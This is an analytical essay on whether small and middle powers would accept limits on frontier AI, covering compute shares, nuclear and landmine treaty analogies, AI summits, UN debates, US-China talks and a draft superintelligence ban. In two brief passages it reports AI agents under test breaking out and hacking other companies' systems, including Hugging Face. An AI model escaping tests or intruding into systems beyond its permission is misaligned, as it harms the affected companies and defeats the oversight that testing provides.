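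The gap is also large in the skills that matter most for cyber power. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave the downloadable model 21% of the available credit for building software exploits, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. UK AISI warns that its four-to-seven-month estimate does not predict whether downloadable models will match Mythos Preview's sudden jump.

Governments and companies can slow the spread of AI capability. By November 2026 Washington had made it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips in other Asian countries, and American companies had made their models harder to copy. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate that China's lag could grow to nine months as a result. In July one executive had told NDTV that the gap would soon close.

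Cheap autonomous weapons depend much less on frontier AI. Ukraine, which has almost no large warships, used sea drones and missiles to push much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea. Some Ukrainian aerial drones have a small onboard computer whose software keeps them on target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. These weapons are the best evidence that technology can make up for a country's small size, but a treaty on frontier AI would not affect them.

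### Who can build frontier AI

Few countries can build frontier AI, though many can use what others release. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the European Union's share of global capacity at about 5%. The writer Dror Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database of notable models that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models.

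A country that wants to join them has to outspend private companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters this year at about $670 billion, roughly twice Finland's annual GDP. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a country that buys 1% of the world's new chips this year has to buy about 2.5 times as much computing power next year to keep that share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of global compute in 2031, China 15% and all other countries outside the United States 11%, a distribution hardly more even than today's.

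Smaller countries also depend on the leading AI countries for access. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to disable the models, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Anthropic has since released newer models, but every foreign government could see that Washington was able to cut off its access. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

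A downloaded model offers some protection because no foreign government can switch it off. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used the downloadable model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But downloadable models come mostly from China. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that in September 2025, 63% of the new models that developers on Hugging Face had adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights, smaller countries would keep the old models but slowly fall behind.

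AI lets a small state do things it could not do two years ago, but its larger rivals can do them too and can run many more copies of the models at once, so it is unclear whether AI improves the small state's position. Cyber attacks may be an exception, because a small state has fewer computers to defend and can gain a lot from one success. This was possible even before the latest models. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

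### Limits on building and limits on use

A small state would lose very different things under different treaties.

| Limit | What most smaller states would give up | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on the largest training runs, the same for every country | Better models from abroad, for a time | All released models, and room to catch up |
| Quotas that freeze each country's current share of compute | The chance to build a large AI industry | All released models |
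| A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models | New models that no foreign government can switch off | Older downloaded models and paid access |
| A ban on autonomous weapons | A cheap defence against a larger army | Conventional forces |

According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), India has long argued that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capability. This is a fair objection to quotas that hold each country at its current level, but a weak one to a common ceiling. Suppose the leader's largest training run uses 10^27 operations and a smaller country's uses 10^25. Under a common ceiling of 10^27, the leader can't train anything larger, while the smaller country can increase its runs a hundredfold. Under the quotas, the leader keeps its hundredfold advantage for as long as the treaty lasts.

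A ceiling on AI capabilities might help smaller countries. If the most advanced models stopped improving, downloadable models would gradually catch up, and governments would have more time to train staff and buy chips. But smaller countries would lose the benefits that better American and Chinese models would have brought them, such as new medicines, and a poor country may have more to gain from these than a rich one. A poor country might also doubt that the United States and China would stop.

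A ban on releasing model weights is harder for smaller countries to accept because it affects models they already use. The case for a ban is that a release cannot be undone. UK AISI explains that once a model is public, users can remove its safeguards and run copies that nobody can monitor. A small state with weak cyber defences might therefore gain from a ban, but only if it trusted the United States or China to keep selling it access.

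### The nuclear bargain

Smaller states accepted an unequal limit in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, these members have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

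Smaller countries also pushed for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland campaigned for a non-proliferation agreement from 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution in 1961. A state without the bomb had good reason to want its neighbours to stay without it too. Many also relied on an ally's nuclear weapons, as West Germany and Japan did, and most had little prospect of building their own. They gave up a right they were unlikely to use and gained some assurance that others would not build the bomb either.

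India refused to join and called the treaty discriminatory. After its nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, described the system as "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American pressure also stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

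Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) think that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. The United States and Russia still hold about 90% of the world's 12,241 warheads (Geo News, 2026, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*). In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Negotiators had already dropped a call for Washington and Moscow to start talks on a successor to New START. The immediate cause of the failure was a dispute over Iran, and the previous two conferences had also each broken down over a single regional issue (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, all three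 parts of the original bargain.

Resentment has made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hard to strengthen, but no member left in protest after its review conferences failed in 2015 and 2022. States seem to stay in an unequal treaty as long as leaving would bring them little and might lead a neighbour to leave as well.

A US-Chinese cap on frontier AI would be less unequal than the NPT, because it would first restrict the two countries that have the technology, whereas the NPT mainly restricted countries that did not have the weapon. Smaller states would have a stronger complaint if the cap also banned other countries from reaching the same level. They would want something in return, as the non-nuclear states did. The Indian Express columnist's condition of fair access to compute and models is an obvious AI version of the right to civilian nuclear power. A promise of such access would be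 harder to honour, because the civilian and military uses of AI are hard to separate.

### Leaving the landmine ban

Landmines offer a small army some of what AI drones do. They are cheap, they slow a larger attacker, and a country can make them without advanced industry. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and most of the states that accepted the ban were small or medium-sized. Finland and Poland became members only in 2012.

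Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine led five of Russia's neighbours to leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025, and the last exit, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland cited the worsening security situation, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026). It plans to buy a million mines for €100 million. President Alexander Stubb has said that Finland will stockpile them and not use them in peacetime.

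The Finnish parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, so support for it crossed party lines. The threat had changed, and the state that posed it had not joined the ban. Ukraine, a member, could not leave as easily, because under the treaty a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. It instead announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow.

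The landmine withdrawals support the claim about small states, but only for those facing a larger neighbour. The five countries that left had kept to the ban for years, and all of them border Russia or its ally Belarus. More than 150 other countries remain in the treaty. Small states in that position would probably refuse limits on AI-guided drones too, unless the neighbour accepted the same limits and others could check that it complied. Compliance would be hard to check because nobody has a good way to inspect a drone's software.

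These countries may still accept limits on frontier AI. Stubb's government published the call for control of frontier AI in September 2026, two months before the details of its mine purchase became public. Zaghloul (2026) points out the apparent contradiction in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*. The two policies are consistent if each is judged by how it affects Finland. Mines would help Finland defend a border of about 1,300 kilometres, while a cap on frontier training would mostly restrict other countries because Finland has no frontier AI developer.

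### What middle powers want

Middle powers asked for controls on frontier AI in September 2026, and the United States and China declined to sign. By the end of October more than 30 political leaders had backed the request, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). If smaller countries expected AI to make them the equals of great powers, they should have been the ones to decline.

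Signing a declaration requires little of a government, though. After the AI summit in New Delhi in February, Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* described countries other than the two leaders as signing empty statements while fear of missing out drove them on. Governments that signed the September call have not had to give up a data centre or a model. The United Arab Emirates, for example, signed it while competing to host large AI clusters. A binding limit on data centres would test its position much better, but so far nobody has offered it one.

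The Tribune notes that India, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom did not sign. These countries have more to gain from AI development than most signatories do, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. But they also have close ties to Washington, which opposed the idea, so they may have stayed out more for diplomatic reasons than because they hoped to catch up. The Tribune suggests that India preferred to keep its options open. Canada and Germany signed even though they have AI industries of their own.

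A middle power's interest in a limit depends on whether it expects to build, host or only use advanced AI. A country that mainly uses AI would want guaranteed access and protection from accidents and attacks that start elsewhere. A country that hosts data centres earns money from the AI race and would lose some of it under a limit. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some control over their technology. If that is right, most of them would gain more from having a say in the rules than from staying outside them and trying to catch up.

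### When one holdout matters

Most countries could stay outside a treaty on frontier development without doing it much harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. On that estimate, a holdout with 10,000 H100s would have about 0.06% of the total. But a small share does not guarantee safety, because 100,000 chips would be only 0.6% of the total and could break a ceiling of 10^27 operations within a year. The risk depends on how many chips one developer can use together.

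Treaty members would have some control over that number. Almost all leading AI chips come from TSMC, so a holdout could not easily equip itself if Taiwan and the main chip designers cooperated. It would be much more serious if a supplier such as Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea refused to join, because that country could supply every other holdout. Nuclear suppliers tightened export controls in response to India's first test in 1974. This made isolation damaging for India, but it kept its weapons and won an exemption from the suppliers' rules in 2008.

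Countries that neither build frontier AI nor make chips can also matter, because chips pass through them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, and estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI described in April 2026 as generally legal under American rules. A treaty that limited Chinese computing would therefore need the cooperation of countries like Malaysia.

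One capable holdout is enough to defeat a ban on releasing model weights. If one developer publishes a model, any government or criminal group can copy it, even in countries that signed the ban. The Indian Express columnist makes this point about China, whose downloadable models fall outside rules that cover only Western developers. A French or Emirati company could have the same effect if it reached the frontier. The nuclear treaty faced a milder version of the problem when the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His buyers still had to build and run the machines for years, whereas a government that downloads a model can start using it within days.

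## The AI negotiations up to December 2026

Governments have negotiated about AI since 2014, at first about weapons and since 2023 about frontier models. They have concluded one binding treaty, which has not entered into force and would not limit frontier development if it did. The other results are declarations, voluntary pledges and agreements to continue talks.

### Autonomous weapons

The oldest negotiations concern lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human control. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

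Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in 2019 the parties adopted 11 non-binding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. At the review conference of December 2021, Russia, the United States and a few others stopped the rest from going further, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. The Biden administration preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what existing law requires.

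Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons then went to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but are not binding. In 2023, 164 states voted in an Assembly committee for a resolution on the urgent need to address these weapons. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Two years later the United States voted against a stronger resolution that looked ahead to treaty negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

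The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines (KPBS, *Killer robots*, 2026). At 4:30 on the Saturday morning, delegates agreed a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the diplomats wrote "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

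The Geneva decision restricts no weapon. Every party joined it, because the consensus rule lets an opponent weaken a text by taking part in the talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to finish one by the end of 2026.

The Biden and Trump administrations both opposed binding rules, so the change of government explains little of this outcome. The value of autonomous weapons explains more, because the strongest opponents of such rules are countries that develop these weapons. Verification is also an obstacle. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that criminals and other private groups can easily buy or even build autonomous weapons, so a treaty could bind armies while others kept the technology. But in Geneva the United States asked for more time and non-binding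 rules, not for better verification.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit on the safety of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Both the United States and China signed, which was an achievement, but the signatories promised only to study the risks and cooperate.

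The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more specific promises, mostly from companies. Sixteen developers, including one from China, pledged to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Of all the summit commitments, this came closest to limiting frontier development, but it was voluntary and each company set its own thresholds. In a separate ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement.

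| Summit | Main text signed by governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI may cause catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Work on thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing the benefits of AI | Signed | Signed |

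In Paris about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The New Delhi declaration had more than 80 signatories, including the United States, China and Britain. By then the focus had shifted from catastrophic harm to access and economic benefits, and the declaration relied entirely on voluntary action.

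None of the four texts is binding, and none would have slowed an American or Chinese developer. The value of frontier AI therefore cannot explain why the United States refused to sign in Paris, unless officials feared that a harmless statement would lead to a harmful one. Opposition to international governance in principle is a better explanation. At New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told delegates that his government rejected global governance of AI, but the United States still signed the declaration.

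China's choices about which texts to sign are also hard to interpret. It signed the broadest texts but not the Seoul statement, which came closest to calling on governments to define the threshold for dangerous AI. One missing signature is weak evidence, and China did not fully explain its decision.

### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, but China has not signed.

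The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records a single ratification, by the EU, on 15 May 2026. The EU ratified for its 27 members, which together count as one party, and it is not itself a member state of the Council. The three required ratifications must come from the Council's 19 other members. The Council of Europe lists Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine among the signatories.

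Parties would have to make sure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the exemptions are wide. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to work that protects its national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. Each party may apply the rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, praises the treaty's flexible principles but expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit its effect. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's scope to the setting in which governments negotiated it. The research exemption would cover a company training an unreleased frontier model, and the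 company would quite possibly be exempt as a private company too.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law". A government gains a reputation for supporting human rights by signing, but ratifying takes parliamentary time and legal review. Entry into force would also create a conference of the parties to interpret the convention and monitor how governments carried it out. Signing has some legal weight, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify it.

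The Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime also needed five ratifications and took two years and seven months to enter into force. The AI convention is only two years and three months old, so the delay is not strong evidence of failure. Biden's administration signed it four months before Trump took office, which may explain why the United States has not ratified, but Norway and Switzerland have not ratified either, so a change of government cannot explain most of the delay. The convention is one of those treaties that are already weak when governments sign them, and its limits gave the powers that might have objected little reason to do so.

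### The American reversal of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other governments against burdening American companies with regulation and against AI partnerships with authoritarian states.

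In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a rule on AI chip exports two days before companies had to comply with it. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last week in office. It would have let about 18 close allies buy American AI chips freely, barred China and other adversaries from buying them, and capped sales to most other countries.

All this took less than four months. Congress had written none of these measures into law, so the new president could undo them alone. This gives Chinese officials little reason to trust an American promise about AI.

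The reversal is weaker evidence about treaties, because no other country had accepted limits in return for these measures. Some governments welcomed the end of the chip caps. Parts of the old policy survived. The ban on selling China the best chips stayed, with exceptions, and the government's AI Safety Institute continued to test models after the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's international network of testing bodies also dropped "safety" from its name and kept working.

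### September 2026 at the United Nations

The United States had previously supported some UN involvement in AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-drafted resolution on safe AI, with China among the co-sponsors. In July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. Both resolutions were non-binding. By February 2026 the US position had hardened, and the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, which 117 countries approved.

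On 1 September 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Three weeks later Finland and Norway launched the call for control of frontier AI. The United States, China, France and Britain were all missing from the first list of supporters, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call is not binding, and it does not create an institution or define the capability thresholds at which states would meet, so governments would still have to negotiate everything that might cause disagreement.

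The UN Security Council debated AI on 23 September. Kratsios told the council that talks among governments "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". According to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026), he said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with new global structures, and that each country should make its own laws. He accepted cooperation on best practices. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Britain's foreign secretary said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and that France's foreign minister asked for an international framework.

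Kratsios argued that the United States was already keeping AI safe and should carry on, not that China would cheat. In game-theoretic terms, this means that mutual restraint is worth less to the United States than mutual racing. If he meant it, better monitoring would not bring the United States into a treaty. But governments often open with harder positions than they end with, and a country that believes it is ahead has an obvious reason to sound uninterested.

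China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency-response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" and called for open-source development, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. In July 2025, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and offered to host it in Shanghai.

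China risks little by supporting oversight as long as the United States refuses it. Beijing has not said publicly that it would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. It also did not join the September call, whose signatories asked for independent evaluators with enough access to assess models. China may have objected to that request, or it may simply not have wanted to join a European initiative three days before Xi Jinping met Trump. Its complaint about hegemony suggests that it would want an end to American chip controls as part of any treaty.

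The EU's position is clearer, and it would probably lose less from limits on development. Its AI Act already puts legal duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, whatever their nationality. The Act relies on access to the European market, so it can bind American companies without a treaty, but it cannot oblige the United States or China to slow down.

### What the companies signed

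In September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's now-preferred term for AI. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" have four layers of controls and audits. Government lawyers would strike both words from an enforceable agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise, according to *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. The word "will" appears only where the companies undertake to meet regularly on standards. The article also describes the accord as less detailed than the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023.

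The accord has since gained deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials announced them at a meeting with the companies on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have independent board members review its compliance. Outsiders can check whether companies meet these deadlines, but a company that misses them breaks no law.

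France sought a wider agreement on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of test results and compliance with safety standards set by national authorities. Ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as did the governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

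Five of those six governments had already signed the September call, so the Paris meeting added only France. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The signatories did not agree on a common limit to the risk that a model may pose. Google and Meta had accepted Trump's accord in September, so they do not refuse every safety pledge. They may have preferred that accord because it did not involve foreign governments, or because their own president was asking them to sign it.

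### Trump and Xi

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for a treaty on frontier AI, have dealt with each other directly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing meeting led to a Board of Trade for tariff cuts, and the Washington meeting produced the main arrangements on AI.

The White House announced on 25 September that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. A meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the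 summit, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

In a speech to an American audience on 10 November, reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described the incident channel as agreed and said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Nine days later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported only that the two sides had agreed in principle to "explore" such a channel. At the September meeting, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

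After the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed on human control of military decisions that use AI. He described the scope of the understanding in two ways in one interview, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, as AsiaOne reported. According to VOA, the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. China's account of the meeting referred more generally to keeping the technology under human control.

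A spoken promise between heads of state can bind under international law if they intend it to, but nothing in the record suggests that Trump and Xi did. The understanding was easy to reach because neither army wants software to start a war on its own. The Biological Weapons Convention, which also had no inspectors, was easy to agree for a similar reason. Two days after Shenzhen, the United States helped keep a binding mandate out of the Geneva decision on autonomous weapons. This was consistent with the understanding, because a general can order an operation in which drones then choose their own targets.

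On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump again rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Three days earlier, the United States had restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and China had threatened countermeasures.

The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Taken literally, the remark is a reason to doubt American commitments, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and Xi, who has no term limit, will probably have to deal with someone else. Chinese scholars who commented on the meeting saw this weakness. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that domestic politics must not hold the relationship hostage. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University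 said that frequent summits become valuable only when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents.

Trump's party had lost ground in the midterm elections a few weeks before. This does not obviously make an AI agreement less likely, because a treaty would have needed many Democratic votes in the Senate anyway, and Democratic voters are more inclined than Republicans to think that AI is moving too fast. After the election Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, asked Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Zhu, however, worried that anti-China feeling would revive in Washington. The losses might also make Trump keener on a quick success abroad, though one consultant at the summit expected him to seek it in farm exports, where agreement is easier than on AI.

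### The same question under two presidents

Most of the American refusals since 2025 come from one administration, and several motives could explain them equally well. Trump may think AI is too valuable to limit, distrust China, dislike international bodies, or want to please AI companies. Comparing him with Biden helps distinguish some of these motives.

| Question | Biden administration | Second Trump administration |
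|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Opposed, 2021 | Opposed, 2026 |
| General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons | In favour, 2023 | Against, 2025 |
| Declarations on responsible military AI | Signed, 2023 and 2024 | Did not sign, 2026 |
| Declarations at AI summits | Signed, 2023 and 2024 | Refused in 2025, signed in 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, 2024 | Has not ratified |
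| Understanding with Xi on human control | Use of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Military decisions, 2026 |

The row on military AI refers to a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States backed the declarations from the summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

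The change from Biden to Trump mostly affected non-binding texts. Neither administration offered other countries a binding limit on frontier development, and both opposed a binding limit on autonomous weapons. They came closest to continuity in their dealings with China. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and two years later Trump reached a looser understanding with China on the same idea.

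The comparison is imperfect. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution demanded more than the 2023 one, so the American vote might have changed under Biden too. More important, Biden left office before AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, and before the heads of the leading AI companies asked governments for international standards. Nobody knows whether a Democratic administration would have offered limits in response.

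The American record gives the least support to distrust of China as the reason for the United States' refusals. A government that wanted a treaty but feared cheating would ask for inspections, as American negotiators did over nuclear missiles. The administration has instead voted against a scientific panel and asked the G20 not to create oversight bodies, neither of which would have restricted an American company. Those refusals suggest that it dislikes international institutions, and Kratsios's speech also shows how much it values the American lead in AI. The influence of companies is harder to separate from these motives, since the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common standards on the day the United States rejected them.

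Fear of the next American president may well influence China's leaders, but there is little evidence of this in the negotiations, because the United States has made no offer for China to reject.

### The G20

The next meetings will take place under the G20, whose leaders Trump hosts in Miami in mid-December. He and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time this year. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the role to broker a global agreement on AI and presents Britain as a neutral mediator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

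Burnham hopes countries will agree a "pact" on common standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, reports that few people know what form it would take. Burnham will probably avoid any substantive move in Miami and begin with private talks. One person familiar with the plans suggested a coalition of willing countries modelled on the group that supports Ukraine, though that group has worked for almost two years on security arrangements that do not yet exist.

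A coalition could go ahead without the United States or China, as the countries that banned landmines did in 1997, but most of its members would have no frontier developer to restrain. If Burnham insists on including both powers, he will need a text that the United States can accept without seeing it as global governance. The declaration the United States signed in New Delhi suggests that such a text might contain very little.

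## Draft treaties and substitutes for them

Governments have not begun to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI, but researchers have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 15-article treaty between the United States, China and any other state that would join. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. They favour halting progress towards it, for decades if necessary.

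### A draft ban on superintelligence

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

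Better algorithms would soon undermine these limits. The drafters estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations to train when governments sign would need fewer than 10^22 a little over four years later, and inspectors would no longer see it. Scher and colleagues therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. The drafters estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 such researchers, a few hundred of them critical. These research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft for a democracy to accept. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the government can suppress research of this kind. The closest case, over a magazine's plan to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, ended in 1979 when the government dropped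 it.

An Executive Council of the United States and China would run the agreement by consensus. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites would also need consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. This procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but there an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. The two countries' own intelligence agencies would back up the inspections.

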